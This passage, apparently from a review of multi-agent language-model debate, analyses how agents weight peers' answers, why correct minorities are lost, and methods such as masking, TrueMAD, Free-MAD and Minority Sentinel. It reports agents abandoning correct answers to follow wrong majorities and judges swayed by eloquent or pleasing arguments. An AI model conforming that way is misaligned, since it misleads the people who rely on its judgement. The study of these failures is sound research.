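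| Qwen3.5-9B | All questions | Knowledge | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning only | 1.31 | 1.93 | 1.39 |
| Full responses | 1.95 | 2.86 | 1.97 |
| Reasoning's share of the two parts | 69% | 66% | 70% |

For Gemma-4-E4B, reasoning's share was 60%. These shares may be somewhat too high, because removing the final-answer line doesn't remove a conclusion stated earlier in the reasoning. They also don't show that agents prefer good reasoning to bad. Reasoning's share was about the same on questions of knowledge as on questions of values, most of which have no correct answer.

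Agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning of their own. Batra stopped agents just after they had read their peers' responses and forced them to answer. In cases where Qwen changed its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. An agent may well compare arguments while reading them, but the critique it writes afterwards is poor evidence that it did.

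Influence also depends on things unrelated to quality. When Batra relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own, the odds moved toward that response by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for Gemma. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed arguments from the interaction. Each model started with its own meaningless five-letter label, and the agents took turns naming labels and remembered the last 20 they had heard. In all seven model families, including Claude 5 and GPT-5, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. A strong model can therefore win over a group without giving reasons, so its success in a debate doesn't show that it had the better argument.

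### Hiding responses that look wrong

*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* has two ways of choosing which responses to hide, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. In the first version, the model judges whether each response is right, and the system hides those it rejects. A strictness setting determines whether the system also hides responses judged uncertain. The second version keeps only the response with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording was most predictable to the model. Perplexity is closer to a measure of confidence, so only the first version assesses the argument.

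The paper's case for masking assumes that an agent that reads $N_e$ wrong responses answers correctly with probability $e^{-\alpha N_e}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means that wrong responses mislead it more. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, hiding two of three wrong responses raises this probability from 0.41 to 0.74. But the formula leaves out correct responses, so it can't account for the harm of hiding one. It even implies that an agent would be certain to answer correctly if every response were hidden.

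In the experiments, three agents answered and then revised once. The results below average five runs, which varied by roughly 2 to 6 points.

| Accuracy | Vote over six answers | Plain debate | Judgement mask | Perplexity mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 39.2% | 43.0% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
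| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 41.4% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.2% | 31.2% | 30.8% | 30.8% |

Neither mask reliably beat plain debate, and for the two maths models the vote beat both masks. The largest gain was on MATH, where the perplexity mask raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 9.0 points over plain debate, to 80.2%. A vote over six answers scored 82.0% with fewer tokens, so the mask mostly recovered points that debate had lost. The masks also identified wrong responses best on the easier benchmarks, where agents need the least help.

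Jin and colleagues later tested both masks with three agents and three rounds. The next table shows the change from plain debate, in percentage points, for TruthfulQA and for the average of the other three benchmarks (MATH-500, economics and engineering).

| | Judgement mask: TruthfulQA | Judgement mask: other three | Perplexity mask: TruthfulQA | Perplexity mask: other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
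| Qwen2.5-7B | −12.1 | −8.4 | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −13.2 | +3.0 | −13.8 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −26.4 | 0.0 | −24.4 | +1.9 |

For Qwen3-8B and Gemma, masking did little harm outside TruthfulQA and sometimes helped. On TruthfulQA, it left all three models less accurate than a single agent. A model is likely to share the common misconception there and mask the responses that avoid it. Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the size of the losses.

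### Advice on a particular peer's reasoning

TrueMAD, a system by Bao and colleagues, keeps every response visible. Before each revision, every agent reads each peer's response separately and writes advice to that peer. The advice can support a step, point out an error, fill in a gap or ask a question. The recipient then revises its answer and is free to ignore the advice. The system assigns no numerical weights and relies on the advice to draw attention to the steps that matter.

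Bao and colleagues measure the effect by dividing the correction rate by the harmful-flip rate, $c/h$ in the earlier notation. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, this ratio was 0.85 for ordinary debate and 1.96 for TrueMAD. A correct agent in ordinary debate was therefore more likely to abandon its answer than a wrong agent was to find the correct one.

Ordinary debate still raised average accuracy on AIME, because most agents started wrong. A round with a ratio of 0.85 lowers accuracy only if more than 46% of the agents are already correct, according to the earlier break-even formula. A ratio of 1.96 raises that threshold to 66%. The ratio doesn't show how often agents change their answers, since rates of 2% and 1% give the same ratio as 40% and 20%.

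The next table gives the average accuracy of individual agents. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025, with four agents and five rounds.

| | AIME | GPQA Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.1% | 52.8% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate with an instruction to evaluate peers critically | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Debate with general notes on the group's responses | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
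| Debate with critiques of the agent's own response | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| TrueMAD | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

The versions with notes and self-critiques make as many extra model calls as TrueMAD, so those calls alone don't explain its lead. But on AIME, agents that critiqued their own responses achieved more than half of TrueMAD's gain over ordinary debate. The remaining difference is about two questions out of 90, in three runs that each started from new first answers. Peer advice has a clearer advantage on the other two benchmarks, where self-critique helped little or did harm.

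TrueMAD helped most on questions that at least half of the agents initially got wrong, where it beat ordinary debate by 7.1 points on average. When only one agent was correct, another was also more likely to switch to the correct answer by the next round. The gain on AIME carried over to GPT-4.1-mini, which rose from 62.9% to 67.3%, and to Qwen3-32B, which rose from 24.0% to 27.7%.

The accuracy of the final vote also improved, by an average of 3.5 points over ordinary debate. But with four agents, TrueMAD requires 12 pieces of advice in every revision round, so a five-round debate takes 68 model calls instead of 20. Bao and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a vote over the first answers, or a larger vote using as many model calls as TrueMAD, and either might do as well.

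### Training agents to critique what they read

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the agent that reads a debate to judge its arguments. They start from the tally model, in which counting every response equally makes an agent's belief a martingale, and add a term for what they call private critique. After reading the debate, an agent adds one count for each response, plus further counts that reflect its own assessment.

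Let $S$, $p$ and $n$ have their earlier meanings, and let $w$ be the weight of each response. The critique adds $m$ counts, of which $\beta_1$ go to the correct answer. If the agents it reads have an average belief of $p$, then

$$E[p'] - p = \frac{E[\beta_1] - mp}{S + m + wn}.$$

Belief in the correct answer rises when $E[\beta_1]/m$ is greater than $p$, meaning that the critique gives that answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does. The same condition applied to weights on peers' responses.

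Suppose an agent has six counts for the correct answer and four against, reads five responses of weight 1, and adds five counts of its own. If four of its own five counts go to the correct answer on average, its expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If only two do, as might happen when the agent shares its peers' misconception, its expected belief falls to 0.55. The condition becomes stricter as belief grows. A critique that gives the correct answer 80% of its counts raises a belief of 0.6 but lowers a belief of 0.9.

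Liu and colleagues train a model on maths problems with known answers. The model first writes eight solutions to each problem. In the more successful version, the system picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. It presents one as the model's own earlier response and the other as a peer's, in random order so that the model can't learn to favour a position. The model then criticises the points of conflict and answers again. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers before and after this exchange.

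The next table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. In each debate, five agents revise once. The figures are averages over MATH-500, AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition) and AIME 2024 and 2025.

| | Ordinary training: vote → debate | Debate training: vote → debate | Debate training: larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% | 37.4% |
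| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% | 65.0% |

One round of debate improved on the first vote by 1.7 to 4.9 points when the agents had been trained on debates, but made almost no difference after ordinary training. Agents trained on debates also moved from wrong to right more often on all four benchmarks, and from right to wrong less often on three. Prompting alone didn't have this effect. When Liu and colleagues prompted ordinarily trained Qwen3-4B agents to reflect on the responses, debate lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and when they prompted them to verify the responses, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Agents trained on debates gained 1.5 and 3.7 points with the same prompts.

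A larger vote, over 32 answers on AMC and AIME and four on MATH-500, still did better than debate for all three models. By the earlier token formula, the debate takes as many tokens as 10 to 30 independent answers, depending on how long the answers are compared with the prompts, so a vote over 32 used somewhat more. Without a vote that uses the same number of tokens, it is unclear whether the trained critique improves accuracy more than extra answers would. The training clearly helped in another way, since the models' votes also became more accurate.

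The benefit was much smaller outside mathematics. On questions about common sense, medicine and human preferences, debate improved on the vote by only 0.2 points on average. A model may learn to spot errors in algebra without becoming better at judging other kinds of argument.

### Checks from outside the models

When an answer can be tested directly, the test is usually a stronger signal than the agents' judgement. If a check passes correct answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $s/f$ and a failure multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. A set of program tests with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.2$ multiplies the odds by 4.75 after a pass and divides them by 16 after a failure. The logarithm of this factor can serve as a weight in the vote. The test result also does not depend on how many agents wrote the same program, so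 it can expose a shared mistake that agreement would hide.

A proof checker goes further, because it accepts only proofs in which every step follows from the rules. Minegishi and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which about ten thousand OpenAI agents working in parallel produced a formally verified proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The checker guarantees only the theorem as written in its formal language, so someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

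Retrieved sources are weaker evidence. A source can confirm a date or a quotation, but it can also repeat a common misconception. An agent must also judge whether the source supports the claim, so the check still relies on a model's judgement. Program tests have a similar weakness if the agents write them, because an agent that has misread the task may write tests that expect the wrong result.

A reliable checker removes much of the reason for debate, because the system can check the first answers and return one that passes, even if only one agent gave it. Debate can then help only on questions where every first answer fails, and the alternative there is to generate new answers. For five agents whose written answers make up a fifth of the tokens in a call, one round of revision uses as many tokens as nine new answers. If each new answer has a 5% chance of being right, at least one of the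 nine is right 37% of the time, and debate would have to succeed more often than that. If the chance is 0.5%, debate has to beat only 4.4%.

Debate seems unlikely to find a correct answer that no agent gave at first. In the earlier support experiment, GPT-4o agents that saw four wrong answers reached the right one only 5.6% of the time. Bao and colleagues also caution that advice can't reliably correct the answer when every agent is wrong. Debate may do better if the agents see why their answers failed, for example from a program's error message, but a single agent could use the same message. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared debate with fresh attempts under the same checker and budget.

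An imperfect checker becomes less useful as the system tries more answers. If only 1% of answers are right and 1% of the wrong ones pass, about half of the answers that pass are wrong. Agreement or argument could then help choose among them.

### When the judge shares the mistake

Without an outside check, all of these methods depend on a model's ability to recognise a good argument. A judge with the same training and gaps as the debaters is most likely to fail on the questions where the debaters need it.

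Suppose three agents give a wrong answer and two give the right one. A judge that keeps 80% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones leaves an average of 1.6 right responses and 0.9 wrong ones, which reverses the majority. If the judge shares the majority's misconception, it might instead keep 30% of the sound arguments and 80% of the unsound ones. That leaves an average of 0.6 right responses and 2.4 wrong ones, so the wrong answer's majority grows from 3:2 to 4:1. As with other weights, good accuracy over a whole benchmark doesn't rule out this failure, and a language-model judge has failed to identify which minority answers were correct.

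Writing style can mislead even a judge that doesn't share the agent's mistake. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* cites work by Agarwal and Khanna in which an eloquent but wrong agent sometimes swayed others. It also cites Khan and colleagues on biases in language-model judges, which can favour arguments that are longer, appear in a particular position, or seem likely to please. TrueMAD, *Learning from Self-Debate* and the puzzle study all used language models to rate arguments, so their ratings could reflect the same biases. Changes in the agents' answers are better evidence, because the researchers scored them against known answers.

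Using a different model as the judge may help, but only if its mistakes differ from those of the debaters. A designer can test this by collecting questions that the debaters usually get wrong and giving the judge one right and one wrong argument for each. The arguments should be similar in length, in random order and without authors' names. If the judge picks the wrong argument more than half the time, weighting responses by its choices will strengthen the mistakes it shares with the debaters.

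## How correct minorities are lost

A correct minority can lose in two ways. Its agents may switch to the majority's wrong answer during the debate, or they may keep the right answer and be outvoted. The system returns the same wrong answer in both cases, but a weighted vote can correct only the second.

### Giving in

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield gave an early account of the first route in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). Agents in their debates often switched from correct to wrong answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them. Debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

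In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, judged whether a student's solution was correct, then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. When the three disagreed at the start, wrong reasoning from peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases, even though the judges could see the reference answer and didn't have to solve the problem themselves.

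Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.81% with one copy to 87.04% with debate. Either the copies rarely disagreed, or debate corrected nearly as many verdicts as it made wrong. The 35% to 40% figure covers only the losses, so it doesn't show whether these agents yielded too readily.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tracked disagreement through a debate. Seven judges from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Kimi-K2.6, first decided separately whether each of 600 programs was correct. In each of three further rounds, they saw the other judges' verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. The true answers came from running every program on a full set of tests. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

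| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Verdicts changed since the previous round | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Panels split four to three | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Before debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and on 16 of these at least one judge dissented. There are only two possible verdicts, so every dissenter was right. After three rounds the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 panels were unanimous. Debate therefore corrected the majority on at most two of the 16 programs, and on the other 14 or more, every correct judge gave in. One judge that had found a real bug withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

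On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, judges changed 276 verdicts in the first round. In six of these cases, the judge had seen a three-three tie. Of the other 270 changes, 260 (96.3%) went toward the majority the judge had seen. This doesn't prove that the majority caused the changes, because most majorities were right, and a judge that looked again and corrected its own mistake would usually move the same way. Shu therefore repeated the first round under other conditions and compared the results on 280 programs.

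| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts, before any second look) | 43.2% |
| No peers, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% |
| Invented peers with random verdicts | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts, no reasoning | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

About 80% of the rise in unanimity occurred without peers, so a debate needs the matched control described earlier. Peers account for the remaining ten points or so, and they may also have influenced which way the judges moved. Reweighting peer responses can't preserve a correct objection that a judge would have dropped without peers.

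The invented peers' verdicts were unrelated to the program. Each was "correct" with probability 0.82, the rate in the judges' own first verdicts, and came with a stock sentence as its justification. Of the judges' subsequent changes of verdict, 89.5% went toward the random majority. This is not strong evidence of herding, because with six verdicts drawn at that rate, the majority is "correct" about 99% of the time when there is no tie. A judge that merely became more lenient on a second look would therefore almost always appear to follow its invented peers. A better test would make "correct" and "incorrect" majorities equally common.

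Whatever its cause, the loss of disagreement removes most of the information a later safeguard could use. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result, trying each judge in turn. Before debate, this could change the outcome for two programs, both from wrong to right. After one round, it changed none. Split votes before debate also helped identify likely errors. Across all 600 programs, the first majority was right on 65.3% of the four-three splits and 85.5% of the rest. By round 3, the votes could no longer be used to tell wrong decisions from right ones.

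These results come from fairly easy cases, because Shu dropped a program whenever any judge's verdict was unreadable. Of the programs dropped in the first round, 31.1% had split the judges four to three, compared with 3.7% of those kept. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in most of the failures. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. The excerpts were also short, which left judges little room to persuade each other with a good argument. A smaller test on 141 MATH-500 problems showed the same pattern, with unanimous errors rising from one to seven after one round.

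How readily a minority gives in also depends on which models are in it. In the first round, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1%. Some of this may reflect differences in accuracy, since a judge that is wrong more often at the start has more verdicts to correct. But when GLM-5-Turbo is correct and in the minority, it is much more likely to keep its verdict and be outvoted than to switch.

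### What remains inside an agent that gives in

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal representations of models that adopt a wrong majority's answer. They used questions with a middle step that nobody in the conversation states. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. The model first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. Ni and Zou checked whether the model still represented Spain when it began its second answer.

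A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, and the final list determines the next token. A "lens" translates the list at an intermediate layer into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary, which roughly shows the words the model is likely to produce. The main lens in this study, the Jacobian lens, bases its translation on how changes at that layer affect the output on average. Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated step, Spain, ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place that never appeared in the conversation. A score of 0 means that Spain ranked in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated place, and the maximum score is 1.

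A high score might only mean that the agent associated Spain with its first answer, Madrid, which was still in its prompt. In a second version of the test, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with the words "(answer submitted)".

| | Gave in: first answer visible | Gave in: first answer hidden | Score: visible | Score: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
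| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The scores cover only agents that gave in. With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the premise of the right answer while stating the wrong one, so they must have been able to work it out from the question. (Madrid and Rome only illustrate the method. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, and most of the evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities.)

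Hiding an agent's first answer also changed how often it gave in, and the change was very large for Qwen3.5-4B. Agents read their own previous responses along with their peers', so a weighting scheme that hides or discounts an agent's own response may cause the group to lose many correct minorities. The effect was reversed for Llama, so a designer would have to test this for each model.

Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it. Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, at least to some degree. To test whether the original premise still mattered, they added its direction to the model's activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in Gemma and Llama the intervention had no effect.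 Some Qwen agents therefore seem to have changed their stated answer even though the original premise could still lead them to the right one.

This doesn't yet provide a better way to vote. When three copies of a model debated freely, Ni and Zou recorded each agent's "latent vote", the candidate answer that ranked highest inside the model. In the first round of revision, the most common latent vote was two to eight points less accurate than the most common stated answer in all four models. The main tests also used only facts that the model knew, which made up 3% to 9% of the full set, and peers that repeated one sentence word for word.

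### Holding out and losing the vote

An agent that keeps the right answer is still outvoted if enough of its peers share a wrong one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Suppose one of three agents is right on a question with four options. If the other two chose independently and evenly among the wrong options, they would agree a third of the time, and otherwise the vote would be a three-way tie. If they instead agree 60% of the time, they outvote the correct agent nearly twice as often. Using models from different companies may not prevent this, because Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even with different providers and architectures.

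### How each signal can deepen the loss or prevent it

None of the experiments so far in this section weighted the agents. The table uses simple arithmetic to show what weights would do in the earlier case, where three agents answer A, which is wrong, and two answer B. Each total is the sum of the weights for one answer.

| Signal | Minority loses by more | Totals, A : B | Minority wins | Totals, A : B |
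|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Each agent's weight is the number of agents giving its answer | 9 : 4 | The three are copies capped at 1.11 votes together, the two are different models | 1.11 : 2 |
| Confidence, added up | 0.9 for each A, 0.6 for each B | 2.7 : 1.2 | 0.55 for each A, 0.95 for each B | 1.65 : 1.9 |
| Past accuracy, as log-odds | 80% for each A, 70% for each B | 4.16 : 1.69 | 70% for each A, 90% for each B | 2.54 : 4.39 |

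Weighting responses by the number of agents that agree cannot rescue a minority, because it always adds to the larger side's lead. It doesn't change the result of the vote, which A would have won anyway, but during revision it does harm by increasing the pressure on agents that still answer B to switch. Agreement helps a minority only when the system considers more than the current count, such as whether the agreeing agents are copies of one model. In Ni and Zou's tests, a single wrong peer changed an agent's answer in at most 10% of cases, while three unanimous peers did so in 8% to 90%, depending on the model. Showing three copies' identical answers as one might therefore protect a dissenter, although Gemma gave in less often to five peers than to three. DEAR's lower rate of harmful conformity suggests that a trained controller can also make use of the pattern of agreement.

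Weighting responses by confidence helps a minority if its agents know something the others don't and their scores reflect it, but it helps the majority if the wrong answer is a common misconception, which agents may state confidently. A hesitant but correct agent also has a better chance if its confidence is recorded with its first answer rather than after it has read confident objections. In Lin and Hooi's debates, the correct agent's confidence advantage usually shrank after one exchange, and Cho and colleagues found that unsure agents are the most likely to switch answers.

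Weighting agents by their past accuracy favours whoever is usually right, so it does little for a less accurate agent that is right this time. It may not even protect the strongest agent. Laddha and colleagues ran a debate between Qwen3-4B and two weaker models, which scored 87.8%, 86.0% and 76.9% when judging alone. The debate scored 84.5%, lower than Qwen3-4B alone. Log-odds weights based on the solo scores would be 1.97, 1.81 and 1.20, so the two weaker models would still outweigh Qwen3-4B by 3.01 to 1.97 whenever they agreed against it.

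The record also depends on what the system counts as success. If the true answers are unknown and the system scores each agent by whether it matched the group's final answer, a correct dissenter loses credit every time it is outvoted. For example, an agent might start with a score of 0.70 under the fixed-rate average, which moves 15% of the way toward each new result. After four questions on which it is right and the group is wrong, its score falls to 0.37, making it easier to ignore the next time it is in a correct minority. If the system scored it against the true answers, its score would rise to 0.84, making it harder to ignore. Even with true answers, the record is misleading if the system scores responses after debate, because an agent that was right and gave in counts as wrong.

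Weighting responses by the quality of their arguments helps a correct minority unless the judge makes the same error as the majority, in which case it harms the minority. An outside check, such as Shu's partial test runs, largely avoids this problem.

There is little direct evidence that weights harm a correct minority. The clearest case comes from Jin and colleagues, who saw harmful flips rise with record-based weights for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA.

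### Why giving in is often right

Most minorities are wrong, so a system that always protects them will usually protect an error. The judges initially split on 176 of Shu's 291 programs, and the majority was right in 160 of those cases. Always siding with the minority would have corrected 16 decisions and made 160 correct ones wrong. Although debate removed dissent, it hadn't turned any correct majority wrong by the end.

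An agent can also have good reason to defer without knowing which argument is better. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and two equally accurate peers both disagree with it. If all three answer independently, the agent's answer has a 30% chance of being right, so it should switch. If the two peers always answer alike but independently of the agent, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the chance is 50%. Whether the agent should defer therefore depends on how independent the majority's answers are, which it can't tell from a list of answers.

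Reading the arguments doesn't reliably show a model when to overturn the majority either. Shu recounts an experiment by He and colleagues in which a language model read the full debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points. Hao and colleagues tried instructing agents to resist their peers, but this prevented more corrections than harmful flips.

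### Minorities that are reasonable on questions with no single answer

The questions in all of these cases have known answers, but many questions that people might give to a panel of agents, such as whether a paper deserves publication, do not. A minority view on such a question can be reasonable even though no benchmark could score it as correct.

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, had panels of up to eight language models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. They compared the models with human reviewers at each stage, from independent reviews through rebuttal and discussion to the final decision. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as closely as other humans did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four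 times as correlated as those of humans. Even the combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

Newsroom America reported in *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) that discussion brought the models' ratings closer to one another but not to human ratings. In a separate test, nine models each made the final decision on every paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from other models' reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

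A conference's decision is an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, and human panels also settle on views of their own. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study by Pier and colleagues in which grant reviewers agreed more with their own panel after discussion, but different panels agreed less with one another. Growing agreement within a panel may therefore show only that it has settled on one of several defensible views.

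When experts disagree, accuracy doesn't measure the loss of a minority view, and may even rise because of it. Suppose six of ten expert reviewers would accept a paper and four would reject it, and a benchmark records "accept" as the right answer. Ten agents with the same split have an average accuracy of 60%. If debate persuades all ten to accept, accuracy rises to 100%, although a view held by four of the ten experts has disappeared. If agents were weighted by their past accuracy on such labels, any agent that regularly takes the less common view would also get a low weight, however well it argues.

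*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a related problem with models that judge software-engineering work. On items where human raters disagree, a model's apparent advantage over people depends on which human ratings serve as the reference. The paper recommends scoring a human judge the same way for comparison, reporting results separately by how much the raters agree, and keeping human review for contested items. A similar test for a weighted debate would compare the spread of the agents' answers before and after the debate with the spread among human experts. On this test, the ten agents above would match the experts before the debate but not afterwards.

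## Keeping and recovering correct minority answers

### Before the debate: store the first answers

A system that stores every agent's first answer and reasoning can still return an answer that the agents later abandon. This helps only if at least one agent answered correctly at the start, which is more likely when the first answers vary, as with the diversity-aware initialisation described earlier.

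An outside check is also best applied to the stored answers, because a single round of debate can remove nearly all disagreement. As described earlier, Shu's partial test runs could correct close votes only before the debate. When Shu let the test result overrule any vote, however one-sided, it could still change decisions after the debate, but only one in three of its reversals was right. Shu advises running the check before asking the agents to reconsider their answers, even if each does so alone.

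A system that stores the first answers can compare the first vote with the last and re-examine the questions where they differ. This is more useful than always returning the first majority, which would discard the debate's corrections along with its errors.

### During the debate: count every round and resist the majority

In *Free-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) change both the prompt and the final decision. In the prompt, they warn that some agents may be malicious and ask each agent to name specific errors in its peers' reasoning, check its own reasoning for the same errors, and ignore how many agents support an answer. An agent that can't tell whether its peers are right must keep its own answer.

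The final decision uses a score that covers every round. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points. After revision round $k$, an agent that keeps its answer adds $20/(k+1)$ points to it. An agent that switches takes $25/(k+1)$ points from its old answer and gives $30/(k+1)$ to its new one. Later rounds count for less because the agents have had more time to influence each other.

With one round of revision, an agent that keeps its answer gives it 30 points in total. An agent that switches gives 7.5 points to its old answer and 15 to its new one. Suppose four of five agents first give the correct answer, B, and the fifth gives A. If two of the four then switch to A, A wins the last vote by three to two, but B wins on points by 75 to 60.

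The score can't rescue every correct answer. For two options and one round of revision, B's lead in points works out as

$$11.25 \times (\text{lead in the first vote}) + 18.75 \times (\text{lead in the last vote}).$$

The score can restore an answer that had a majority before the debate and lost it during the debate, but an answer that loses both the initial and final votes can never win.

Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the score separately. They used groups of three or four agents that combined Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a weak model from 2024, with a much stronger one (Qwen2.5-72B or DeepSeek-V3).

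| Average accuracy | Last vote | Score over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One round, ordinary prompt | 54.06% | 61.41% |
| One round, anti-conformity prompt | 55.73% | 64.43% |
| Two rounds, ordinary prompt | 62.71% | 69.17% |
| Two rounds, anti-conformity prompt | 62.50% | 70.42% |

The two-round figures leave out the difficult AIME problems, so the table doesn't show that a second round helps. Within each row, the score adds 6 to 9 points. The effect of the prompt ranges from −0.2 to 3 points, which is small for benchmarks with 80 questions or fewer.

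The score is partly a vote over the agents' first answers, but Cui and colleagues don't report a comparison with a vote over those answers alone. Some of the gain may also come from breaking ties, since four agents often split two against two, which a plain vote can only settle arbitrarily.

Prompting an agent to look for its peers' errors can also make it reject correct answers. In one transcript, an agent given this prompt rejected the correct decoding of a cipher, "ENCRYPTED WORD", and argued that both words should read "ENCRYPTED". Under the ordinary prompt, the agent accepted the correct answer. Hao and colleagues tried a similar instruction, which also blocked corrections.

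### After the debate: decide whether to reverse the majority

If a correct agent is outvoted throughout the debate, the system can recover its answer only by overruling the final vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to decide when to do this. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 independently answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, then debated each for two rounds. The debate ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%). The majority answer was right on 74.3% of all questions. Choosing the lone agent's answer in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

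The classifier uses 22 features of each split debate:

- Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers at the start. One of these, the margin, is always a single vote in a two-to-one split, so it adds nothing here.
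- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the reasoning without knowing the answer. It scores each side from 1 to 5 and notes such things as logical gaps and agents that switched without a real reason.

He and colleagues fed these features to LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It estimates the probability that the minority is right, and the system overrides the majority answer when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To avoid testing the classifier on its own training data, they divided the 686 debates into five parts and tested each part with a model trained on the other four.

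### Net gain and the break-even rule

Net gain is the number of correct reversals, $C$, minus the number of wrong reversals, $W$, divided by the number of all questions, $N$. The classifier made 39 correct and 9 wrong reversals, so

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{C-W}{N} = \frac{39-9}{1754} = +1.71\%.$$

| Rule for two-to-one splits | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Share correct | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
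| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16% |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37% |
| GPT-4o's reasoning scores only | 7 | 3 | 70.0% | +0.23% |
| Logistic regression on all 22 features | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | +0.68% |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71% |
| Oracle | 175 | 0 | 100% | +9.98% |

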